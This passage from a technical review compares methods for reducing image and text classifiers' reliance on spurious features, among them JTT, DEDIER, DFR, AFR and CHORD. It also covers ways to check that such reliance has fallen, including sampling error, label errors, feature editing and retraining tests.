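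JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA, 72.6% on MultiNLI and 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, it closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, though only about half of it on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell most on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each Waterbirds group is on the list, which is enough to work out roughly what the list contains:

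| Group | Images | On the list | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 70 | 38% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 137 | 13% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% |

JTT's list contains about half of the 240 counterexamples, and a little under half of its entries are counterexamples. An early readout flags nearly all 240, but only 10–20% of the examples it flags are counterexamples. JTT's shorter list misses most of the landbirds on water.

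When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%, even though those images are aligned examples. When they instead replaced every listed image with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The proportions of the groups on the list therefore matter much more than which images are on it. Part of the benefit comes from giving the rarer class more weight, as it probably does in DEDIER.

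Lee and Lee report the effective size of each group after this kind of weighting. With their swapped group names corrected, counterexamples get 39% of the total weight on the Waterbirds dataset, compared with 31% in DEDIER. Waterbirds on water get 45%.

### Why the stopping time matters

Liu and colleagues varied the length of the first training run, T, from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. If training stops too soon, the network still misclassifies many kinds of example. If it goes on too long, the network fits the counterexamples, so they no longer appear in the list of mistakes. The fully trained network of Sagawa and colleagues would have produced a list of about five images.

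Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, explain why a useful window exists at all. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. In the first phase of training, the contribution of each feature to the output grows in proportion to time t:

core: (n_c / n) · C · t

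spurious: ((n_same − n_other) / n) · S · t

Here n is the number of training examples, and n_c is the number in the class. C and S are the squared strengths of the two features. n_same is the number of examples in the class that have the spurious feature, and n_other is the number in the other class that have it.

If the classes are equally large and a share a of each is aligned, the spurious feature contributes more when (2a − 1) · S exceeds C. S has to be only 11% larger than C if 95% of examples are aligned, but five times as large if 60% are. During this phase, the spurious feature pushes aligned examples towards the right label and counterexamples towards the wrong one, so the network's output separates the two groups.

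In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive an inequality of the same form from a different theoretical model. Li and colleagues do the same for NSF, their method based on scattered examples. The agreement is reassuring, but all three models assume that the two features combine additively.

For how long the window stays open, the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar gives a rough idea. In a simplified version with one neuron, the core feature catches up with the spurious one at time

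τ = ln(√g / s) / (2q(1 − q) · g), with g = ln((1 − q) / q)

where q is the share of counterexamples, s is the small initial size of the core feature, and time means training steps multiplied by the learning rate. For s = 0.01, τ is about 18 when 5% of the data are counterexamples and about 59 when 1% are. Rarer counterexamples should therefore leave more time to collect the mistakes. However, the model sees fresh data at every step and can't memorise anything, and memorisation is the other way for counterexamples to drop off the list.

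None of this determines which epoch to choose. Yang and colleagues place the separation in the first few epochs, and in their test on coloured digits, colour alone determined a small network's output until about epoch 2. The best T for JTT was 20 to 30 times that. Epoch counts depend on the learning rate and on how strongly the training penalises large parameters, and JTT's first model needs a strong penalty. People usually find T by trial, using validation examples with group labels. When JTT was tuned for average accuracy instead, it scored 62.5% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

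Some methods avoid having to choose a stopping time. SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, clusters the outputs within each class during the first few epochs and samples small clusters more often, so it doesn't depend on the model making the right set of mistakes. Kumar's blurring test works on a fully trained network. An early readout requires choosing a layer instead of an epoch. On Waterbirds, the choice of layer seems to matter less than the choice of epoch, since any of the first three stages worked reasonably well.

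### Fixed and refreshed lists

DEDIER recalculates its weights after every epoch. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with JTT, replacing the list at intervals with the current mistakes of the second network. They retuned all the settings for each interval:

| New list every | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 77.1% |
| 20 epochs | 72.1% |
| 30 epochs | 86.8% |
| 50 epochs | 88.6% |
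| Never | 86.7% |

Frequent updates made the results much worse. A related method that always trains on the examples with the highest current loss had the same problem. Those examples included nearly all of the waterbirds on land at some points in training, but as few as 20% of them at others.

DEDIER may avoid this problem because its list is more stable than JTT's. JTT's second network learns the listed examples because of their extra weight, and they then leave the list and lose that weight. DEDIER's readout keeps misclassifying counterexamples throughout training, even as the later layers learn to classify them correctly, so its list changes little and can be refreshed often. If this explanation is right, moving the readout close to the output risks making the list unstable in the way JTT's is.

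### Small samples and borrowed last layers

Limiting the training data is another way to stop a first model from learning too much. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* trains its bias model on a small sample of the text data, which is enough for the model to learn to rely on word overlap but not to learn the task. The frozen bias model then determines how much the main model learns from each example. The sample size replaces the stopping time as the value that must be chosen without knowing the spurious feature.

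DeTT, the method of Lee and Lee, brings JTT's list into distillation. It splits the student in two:

- **The last layer.** The student gets an exact copy of the teacher's last layer, which stays frozen. If the student's representation has fewer numbers than that layer expects, a small trainable block in between converts it.
- **Everything below.** These layers learn to reproduce the teacher's final representation of each image. The loss is the squared difference between the two representations, multiplied by 50 for images that a separate, briefly trained model got wrong.

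The reasoning was that reliance on spurious features sits mostly in the last layer, so copying a good last layer should remove most of it. The results only partly support this. With the copied layer but without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 89.0%, almost the same as the full method's 89.5%. On Waterbirds it was 71.4%, compared with 87.5% for the full method and 84.9% for plain distillation, so putting a good last layer on a representation learned from skewed images was worse there than not copying the layer at all.

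Lee and Lee also replaced the training images with unlabelled ImageNet photographs, whose backgrounds aren't correlated with bird type. The student reached 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA without any list of mistakes. Someone with a robust teacher and plenty of unrelated images could try this first. Unlike DEDIER, the full method trains an extra model to find the mistakes, and its converting block makes the student larger.

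### Retraining only the last layer

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a second stage that needs much less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with standard training on all the data. The practitioner then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this second step as just logistic regression on the frozen features.

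DFR needs no list of mistakes, but it does need group labels for the small dataset. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, removed that requirement. Their method, AFR, trains the network on 80% of the training data until it converges and refits the last layer on the other 20%. Each of those held-out examples gets a weight proportional to

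β_y · exp(−γ · p)

where p is the finished network's probability for the true label, and β_y is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in the class. The weights are calculated once and then stay fixed. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

With γ = 4.4, AFR gives a counterexample with p = 0.05 about 52 times the weight of an aligned example with p = 0.95 from the same class, which is close to DEDIER's maximum of 55. AFR's weight changes smoothly, so two examples with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505 differ in weight by about 4%, whereas DEDIER's weight jumps as soon as the readout is wrong. At this setting, AFR gave the four Waterbirds groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. The smallest share under DEDIER was 8.5%.

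Holding out data solves the problem of when to stop training the first network. A fully trained network classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, but it still fails on counterexamples it hasn't seen. However, the second dataset is small. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 48 counterexamples, and only about 11 of them are waterbirds on land.

Setting γ to 0 in AFR leaves only the class balancing, which provides the control that DEDIER lacks. After storing the frozen features, a practitioner can refit the last layer in less than a minute, and so can try hundreds of settings in the time JTT needs for a few.

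### Is the core feature already there?

Refitting the last layer can only help if the layers below already represent the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that JTT assumes the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature, while DFR assumes it eventually learns both but gives them the wrong weights.

Their own results support JTT's assumption and limit where DFR's applies. In simulations with a large enough share of counterexamples, the network represented the core and spurious features in different neurons, so a new last layer could give the spurious neurons zero weight. When counterexamples are extremely rare, the network hardly learns the core feature, and a new last layer would have little information about that feature to use.

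Pretrained networks are in a better position than this theory suggests because they already have useful features. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that the final layer accounted for most of the forgetting of core features, even with very few counterexamples. This strongly supports DFR for fine-tuned image networks. Pretrained features also make Waterbirds an easy test. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) notes that refitting only the classifier of a network pretrained on ImageNet gives about 88% accuracy on the worst group.

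Hameed and colleagues asked whether earlier layers hold useful features that the last layer lacks. They joined the features from every layer of a ResNet-50 into one list and fitted a linear classifier on group-balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then fitted a final classifier on only the features with the largest weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of photographs of skin lesions.

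| Features used | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (DFR) | 86.0% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Selected from all layers | 88.6% | 90.9% | 69.7% |

The gain on CelebA is larger than the variation between runs. The gain on HAM10000 isn't, and on Waterbirds the extra layers did harm.

When Hameed and colleagues selected features on balanced data, most came from the deep layers. More came from lower layers when the data was unbalanced, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers. This fits the idea behind early readouts, since a classifier free to use any layer relies more on the lower ones when the data is skewed.

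### The methods side by side

"Trainings" counts full training runs for one choice of settings.

| Method | Source of the signal | Weights | Trainings | Group labels | What the second stage or weighted loss trains | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDIER | Early layer of the student | Refreshed every epoch | One, plus a teacher | Teacher's training data; validation | Whole student | Layer, α, β |
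| Ghaddar and colleagues | Layer 3 of BERT | Refreshed during training | One | None for training; tuned on out-of-distribution test sets | Whole network | Layer, two thresholds |
| JTT | Early time | Fixed | Two | Validation | Whole second network | Stopping time, weight |
| DeTT | Early time, in a separate model | Fixed | Two, plus a teacher | Teacher's training data; validation | All but the last layer | Stopping time, weight |
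| Bias model from a small sample | Too little data to learn the task | From a frozen model | Two, one of them small | None for training | Whole second network | Sample size |
| DFR | Group labels | Equal groups | One, plus a last layer | Small balanced set | Last layer | Size of the balanced set |
| AFR | Held-out examples | Fixed | One, plus a last layer | Validation | Last layer | γ, penalty |

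Comparing only the number of trainings understates the difference in compute. Every new setting for DEDIER means training the student again. A new stopping time for JTT changes its list of misclassified examples, so the second network must be retrained too. DFR and AFR do their compute-heavy training only once.

### Where two-stage methods stand now

The strongest recent methods focus on finding the right examples for refitting the last layer. NSF, from December 2025, treats an example as suspect if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's. It then shrinks the features that separate suspect examples from the rest of their class, and refits the last layer on equal numbers of suspect and other examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.9% with shrinking alone, 86.9% with balancing alone, and 91.4% with both.

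*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHORD, which uses several other pretrained networks, as well as the original one, to divide each class into typical and suspect examples. CHORD accepts a suspect example only if, in the original network's features, it already looks out of place and shrinking the features that produced the division moves it back to its labelled class. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 84.3% with only the original network's features and 89.1% with the other networks added.

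CHORD's comparison gives these worst-group accuracies, for ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| NSF | None | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
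| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| DFR | Validation, also used to refit | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

(The corresponding table for NSF marks JTT and AFR as needing no group labels for validation, which is wrong.)

I would not read too much into the ten-point lead on CivilComments.

Liu and colleagues score that dataset over 16 overlapping groups, while Lee and Lee use four. With four groups, even a small network trained with Group DRO reached 77.3%. Li and colleagues state that every method in their table uses the same groups, but a gain this large over Group DRO on only one dataset suggests a difference in scoring. On the other three datasets, the averages are 85.8% for CHORD, 85.3% for DFR and 86.0% for Group DRO, so CHORD roughly matches the methods that use group labels.

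The Waterbirds figures overstate how well the two new methods, NSF and CHORD, work. Both refit on the validation set, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so they get balanced data without having to label it. CelebA's validation set is about as skewed as its training set, so the 89.1% there is better evidence.

In a side experiment relevant to early readouts, Li and colleagues replaced CHORD's rule for choosing suspect examples with plain classification mistakes. Refitting CelebA's last layer on equal numbers of mistakes and other examples gave 44.4% accuracy on the worst group, less than standard training. Checking the mistakes first, as described above, raised this to 82.3%, and mistakes from linear classifiers on other networks brought it to 84.5%. A raw list of mistakes can evidently be too noisy for refitting a last layer. An early readout's list also has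 low precision, so it would probably need a similar check. An early layer of the same network could also serve as one of CHORD's second opinions, though Li and colleagues didn't try this.

On chest X-rays from CheXpert, worst-group accuracy was 31.2% with standard training, 60.4% with JTT, 70.2% with NSF, 71.4% with CHORD and 74.5% with Group DRO. The first four methods rank in the same order on all four standard benchmarks, but Group DRO beats CHORD on only one of them, MultiNLI.

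Fazla and Hashemi took a different route and changed the data instead of the last layer. They train one model that concentrates on the easiest examples and so learns the spurious feature, then a second model that learns what the first one can't explain. The average loss of an example under each model measures how hard its spurious and core features are. They use these scores to pick 10% of the training set, starting with likely counterexamples, and train an ordinary network on that:

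| Training | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with balanced classes | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| DFR | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Selected 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

DFR does about as well on Waterbirds but scores 9 points lower on the coloured digits, where only 0.5% of the examples are counterexamples, and 7 points lower on UrbanCars-B. This pattern would be expected if the frozen features were missing part of the core feature, but the evidence is only suggestive because the DFR figures for Waterbirds and the digits come from earlier papers. In the first row, balancing the classes gave 81.2% on Waterbirds without any attempt to find counterexamples.

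### The comparison nobody has run

None of the papers above compares an early readout with last-layer retraining on the same model. CHORD's table includes no early-readout method. DEDIER beat JTT by 9 to 12 points on Waterbirds and CelebA at the same network size, but only DEDIER was trained with a teacher model.

A fair test would start every method from the same pretrained network, without a teacher, and allow each the same number of group labels. It would also separate two questions that the existing methods mix together, namely how to find the examples and how much of the network to retrain:

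| | Refit the last layer | Train the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from an early readout | Untested | DEDIER, with a teacher |
| Weights from the final output | AFR | JTT |

If the two rows were equal, the early layer would add nothing to what the final output already shows, and if the two columns were equal, training the whole network would waste compute. The test would need class-balanced training as a control. It should also cover several shares of counterexamples, from 5% down to well below 1%, and at least one network trained from scratch, because the last layer is most likely to fall short under those conditions.

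Until someone runs the experiment, compute is a sensible guide to which method to use. A practitioner who already has a trained model should first refit its last layer, on a small group-balanced set if one is available and with AFR's weights if not. If even the balanced set barely improves the worst group, the final features probably lack the core feature, and the whole network needs retraining. An early readout then avoids JTT's first training run and the search for a stopping time, but requires a search over layers. Someone who has a robust teacher and needs a smaller model anyway must train the student in full whichever method they choose, and an early readout adds little compute.

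## Checking that reliance on the spurious feature has fallen

A higher worst-group accuracy can come from a lucky choice of settings or from a small test group, and even a real gain can disappear with further training. Each check below detects a different failure. The first ones need only published figures or training logs.

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Find out which labels the tuning used | A method that works only if somebody has labelled the groups |
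| Calculate the worst group's sampling error | A gain that is only noise |
| Look at the examples with the largest weights | Wrong labels that the weights amplify |
| Track the training loss on those examples | Weights that no longer affect training |
| Edit the suspected feature and compare predictions | A network that still uses the feature |
| Fit a new last layer on skewed data | Reliance that comes back with new training |
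| Look for a pattern in the remaining mistakes | A second spurious feature |

### Group labels in the tuning

Tiwari and colleagues tuned DEDIER with labelled validation groups, so its scores say little about how it would do without them.

Choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) by average accuracy can select one that fails completely on the worst group. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) added an extra penalty to JTT and used the combination to train a network on CelebA. At the strongest penalty tested, the checkpoint with the best average accuracy scored 0% on the worst group, while a checkpoint chosen by worst-group accuracy scored 73.9%. Average accuracy can't reveal this failure on CelebA because blond men are only 0.9% of the data, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

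The most reliable replacement is to label a few hundred validation examples. If that isn't possible, another option is the rule Orgad and Belinkov used for BLIND, which is to choose the strongest setting that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. For DEDIER, the natural measure of strength is β. The best average accuracy among the eight settings in its Waterbirds sensitivity test was 92.3%, so the minimum would be 87.7%. All eight settings pass, so the rule selects the strongest, β = 4.5. That setting's worst-group accuracy was 90.3%, the same as for the setting Tiwari and colleagues chose with group labels.

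Waterbirds is an easy case, though, because half of its test images are counterexamples and the results hardly depend on β. On CelebA, a 5% allowance is several times larger than the whole group of blond men, so the rule could accept a network that misclassifies all of them. The rule limits the drop in accuracy but doesn't measure whether reliance has fallen, and it assumes that a stronger setting means less reliance. In Deng and colleagues' test, which chose each checkpoint by average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 78.8% at the weakest penalty and 0% at the strongest. A practitioner who uses the rule should therefore check the chosen setting with one of the direct tests described below, which don't need group labels for the whole validation set.

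### Sampling error in the worst group

If a network classifies a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column of the table gives the gap between two networks that would exceed two standard errors if each had its own test images:

| Group | Images | Accuracy | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds test, waterbirds on one background | about 642 | 89.8% | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
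| CelebA test, blond men | about 180 | 89.6% | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Waterbirds validation, waterbirds on one background | about 133 | 90% | 2.6 points | 7.4 points |
| A group of 20 | 20 | 90% | 6.7 points | 19 points |

By this standard, DEDIER's 4.9-point lead over plain distillation on Waterbirds is clear, but its 2.3-point lead over DeTT isn't. On CelebA, even the 5.2-point lead over plain distillation is too small to be clear. The best CelebA results in earlier sections lie between 88.3% and 90.4%, and the test set has too few blond men to rank them. The eight settings in DEDIER's sensitivity test differ by at most 1.9 points, so the test doesn't show which α or β is best.

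The thresholds are somewhat too strict, because researchers usually test competing methods on the same images and some images are hard for every network. The comparison then depends on the number of images on which two networks disagree. If only the first network is right on 7 of the 180 blond men and only the second is right on 5 others, the first leads by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.9. Papers rarely report these counts, but anyone who runs both networks can collect them.

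The "±" figures in most tables measure variation across training runs, not across samples of test images. DEDIER's Waterbirds score has a spread of 0.47 points, but every run used the same test images. More runs would give a better estimate of how the method does on those 642 birds, but wouldn't show whether the birds are typical.

Tuning adds another error. If 100 settings were equally good and their validation scores varied independently with a standard error of 2.6 points, the one with the highest score would look about 6.5 points better than it really is. The actual exaggeration is smaller because all the settings are scored on the same validation images. This error makes the choice of settings partly random, but it doesn't inflate the final test score.

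### When there are only two validation images per group

Delzer and Bender studied what happens when counterexamples are extremely scarce. Apart from one naturally small medical dataset, each training set had 800 images, with eight in each minority group, and each validation set had two images per minority group. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, then tried to correct them with five methods.

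Average validation accuracy was misleading. On microscope images of lymph tissue, where the colour cast of each hospital's images correlated with the diagnosis, one uncorrected network scored 99.0% in validation but only 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size.

Labelled groups were of limited help because each contained only two images. A group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single changed prediction moved the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A network whose true accuracy on a group is 40% has a 16% chance of classifying both images correctly, so a search over 100 settings will probably include several poor networks that look perfect.

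Wrong group labels made this worse. On one version of CelebA, the method RR-ClArC averaged 68.7% over the groups when it used true labels and 57.0% when it used labels estimated by the clustering tool SpRAy. One of the 20 candidates that looked best with the estimated labels would have done about as well as the best network found with true labels, but errors in the validation labels led to the choice of a different one. Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO gave steadier results partly because they tuned only one of its settings. Fixing most of DEDIER's settings in advance should likewise help someone who has very few labelled counterexamples.

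The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups for some of their datasets, with true group labels for DFR and Group DRO:

| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
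| Cancer in lymph tissue; hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| The same, with only one minority group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) creates counterexamples by editing each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, which supports the earlier advice to create counterexamples when they are rare. But the comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data with equal groups. CFKD brought no improvement on the version of the tissue images with one minority group, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The researchers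 didn't test early readouts.

### Wrong labels among the heaviest examples

An early readout can't distinguish a counterexample from a mislabelled example, so DEDIER can give a mislabelled Waterbirds image a weight of around 48. If 1% of the images were mislabelled and got this weight, they would receive about 7% of the total weight. At 5%, they would receive about 27%, more than the real counterexamples.

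Real datasets contain label errors, and Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be partly inaccurate. The best evidence on the damage these errors cause is still Jo and colleagues' experiment with 30% flipped labels, though a real dataset would usually have far fewer errors.

Capping the weights limits the harm from wrong labels. Lowering DEDIER's β from 4 to 3 cuts the largest weight from 55 to 20. On Waterbirds this lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, well within the sampling error, so the lower cap is a reasonable default when the labels are doubtful. But the cap limits the weights of mislabeled examples and counterexamples alike, and someone has to look at the images to tell them apart.

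Sorting the 100 heaviest examples into counterexamples, wrong labels and hard examples is enough to start with. If wrong labels outnumber counterexamples, the practitioner should correct the labels or lower the loss on easy examples instead. In distillation, the teacher's predictions can speed up the sorting. For a landbird over water, a good teacher's prediction matches the label and the readout's doesn't. If both predictions differ from the label, the most likely explanation is a wrong label. This check fails when the teacher has memorised the wrong label, so the predictions should ideally come from a copy of the teacher that didn't train on the image.

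### Weights that stop working

Example weights can lose their effect once a network fits all its training data, as earlier sections mentioned. The reason is easiest to see with two classes and the ordinary label loss. Let s be the amount by which the true label's score exceeds the other label's score. When s is large, the example's pull on the network is roughly exp(−s), so with a weight w it is

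w · exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln w))

A weight of 20 therefore has the same effect as reducing the score difference s by ln 20, or about 3. Training can cancel the weight by raising s for the heavily weighted example until it is 3 points larger than for the others. Early on, s might be 7 for a counterexample and 4 for an aligned example, which is a large gap relative to their size. If training continues until the values are around 100, they would be 103 and 100. The decision boundary depends on the ratio between these values, so by then it is almost where it would have been without weights.

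Early stopping ends training while the 3 points still matter. A penalty on large parameters keeps the scores from growing that far. DEDIER uses both, and on Waterbirds Tiwari and colleagues chose the strongest of their three penalties. Distillation is slightly different because matching a teacher's probabilities doesn't push the scores up without limit. But if the student matches the teacher exactly on every training image, every loss is zero and the weights again make no difference.

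A practitioner can watch for this by logging the unweighted training loss on the examples with the largest weights. If that loss is close to zero while the network still does badly on held-out counterexamples, a larger weight won't help much. It is better to stop earlier, strengthen the penalty or use examples the network hasn't trained on.

Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer with DFR on a balanced subset of the training images, although the method's inventors recommend held-out data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so the loss was tiny and the last layer hardly changed. The exception was the follicle images, where the network started with 81.6% accuracy on the refitting set and DFR raised average group accuracy by 10 points. That refitting set was also much larger, at 372 images, which probably contributed to the gain.

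### Editing the feature

The checks so far concern the data and the training. To test the network itself, a practitioner can change the suspected feature, leave the true label as it was, and compare the predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
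2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening step takes examples that have the pattern but not the label it suggests. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the suggested label more often there than on examples without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the meaning still supports the same label.
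5. The average change in the classifier's probability for the suggested label measures its reliance:

Δp = p(suggested label | edited text) − p(suggested label | original text)

The hypothesis "Tom never left home" follows from the premise "Tom was at home all day", but the word "never" suggests a contradiction. Rewriting the hypothesis as "Tom stayed at home" removes "never" and keeps the label. If the predicted probability of contradiction then falls from 40% to 10%, the change, Δp, is −30 percentage points for this pair. Ravuru and Srivastava count a model as using a pattern if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than 3 points.

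One study found ten patterns in MNLI, including several forms of word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One combination, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten in the data, but neither network depended on it. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a network uses it. Reliance also has to be tested on the network in question, because two networks trained on the same data can use different patterns.

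On film reviews, the test showed no reliance on any of the 13 word patterns it could check. This is a useful control, but the edits had to keep each review positive or negative, so they presumably replaced one sentiment word with another. A result near zero means the network doesn't depend on that particular wording, though it may still use similar words.

Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 edits and found that the label was still correct in 94. An edit that removes one pattern may also change the length or style of the sentence. If several patterns occur in the same text, the method removes them together, so Δp overstates the effect of each. The method also can't find features that a short program can't express, such as topic or tone.

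To check a correction, the practitioner should run the old and new networks on the same saved set of edited examples. The average Δp should move towards zero if reliance on the spurious feature has fallen. The patterns can also supply missing group labels. On CivilComments, refitting BERT's last layer on groups defined by such patterns gave 71.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 59.0% for standard training and a published 70.1% for DFR with hand-labelled groups.

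For images, the practitioner can put the same bird on another background and count how many predictions change. If the feature is hard to replace, the practitioner can mask it instead. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the image regions used by three networks: the one under test, one that predicts the spurious feature, and a reference trained on more balanced data. Masking or suppressing the regions that the tested network shared with the reference greatly reduced the tested network's accuracy, which suggests that the method finds regions the network uses. Masking can also change predictions because masked images look unlike the training data, so the practitioner should mask an unrelated region of the same size for comparison.

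### Whether the reliance comes back

A network can pass an editing test and still contain everything a new classifier needs to use the spurious feature. Deng and colleagues tested this on CelebA with ResNet-18 networks. In one test, they froze each network and fitted a new last layer on the original skewed data. In another, they continued standard training of the whole network for 30 epochs. They also measured how accurately a linear classifier could decode gender from the final representation. The first three columns of figures give worst-group accuracy:

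| Method | As trained | New last layer | After 30 more epochs | Gender decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| JTT | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 93.4% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| DFR with BFR | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO with BFR | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

JTT, DFR and Group DRO nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, but either kind of further training removed almost all of the gain. This matters if another team will fine-tune the network or reuse its representation. If the network will be used without further training, the first column is the relevant one.

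Decodability is a poor test of whether weighting has worked, because a feature can still be available even if the network doesn't use it. Gender is as easy to decode after JTT as after standard training, even though JTT's predictions on blond men are far better. Early layers are even less informative, since DEDIER can succeed while its early readout still relies on the background. The editing test shows whether the network uses the feature.

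BFR, the penalty in the last two rows, pulls the average representations of men and women together within each class and needs a gender label for every training example. It helped Group DRO withstand a new last layer and DFR withstand further training, but it didn't help Group DRO withstand further training or DFR withstand a new last layer. The 63.5% result varied by 12.7 points between runs. After BFR, a linear classifier also decoded lipstick and heavy make-up less accurately, so the penalty removes more than gender information. Some gender information remained, since the classifier still predicted gender with 72.2% accuracy for Group DRO, compared with about 61% from always guessing "woman".

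Deng and colleagues also propose measures for monitoring a network during training. The simplest is the squared distance between the two group averages within each class, averaged over the C classes and divided by the number of features d:

W = (1/C) · Σ ‖μ(c, s = 1) − μ(c, s = 0)‖² / d, summed over classes c

Here μ(c, s) is the average representation of the examples in class c whose spurious feature has the value s. Doubling every number in the representation quadruples W without changing what the network can predict, so we can't use W to rank different networks. BFR minimises almost exactly W, so a fall in W after BFR is unsurprising. For Group DRO with BFR, W was practically zero, but gender could still be decoded from the representation. This is possible because two groups can have the same average representation and still differ in other ways.

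A second measure compares the direction that separates the class averages with the direction that separates men from women across all classes. When most blond people are women, these directions overlap even if the network represents blond men and blond women identically. Deng and colleagues saw this overlap rise while the distance within classes fell. Someone monitoring only the overlap would have concluded that the correction was failing.

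### A second spurious feature

Removing one spurious feature can leave another in place, and small datasets often contain some by accident. Delzer and Bender's datasets contained two correlations they had not planned. When they selected face images so that gender would correlate with blond hair, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead. In their tissue images, a black bar covered part of a few pictures from one hospital, all of them in the same class.

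Achara and colleagues found that distinct patterns can affect different images within one dataset. A heat map averaged over the whole dataset can hide these patterns, so they group the images by which regions the network uses and examine each group's error rate. Their method starts from a known attribute, such as gender or background, so it can show where that attribute influences predictions but isn't designed to discover an unrelated one.

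If nobody knows what the second feature might be, the corrected network's mistakes on held-out data are the best place to start. The practitioner can look closely at the ones the old network didn't make. For text, the practitioner can also repeat UNMASK's screening and editing steps on the corrected network. Any candidate feature needs its own editing test, since a few mistakes can share a background by chance.

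### Larger models

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the classifiers BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny by current standards, and the image results above come mostly from ResNets. UNMASK uses large language models to write and check the edits, but does not test them.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first, statistical part of their method to RewardBench2, a set of human preferences for evaluating the reward models used to train language models. In one of its six parts, length and formatting were associated with the rejected answers. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the preference almost perfectly. These results show what a reward model could learn from such preferences, but the test did not involve a reward model.

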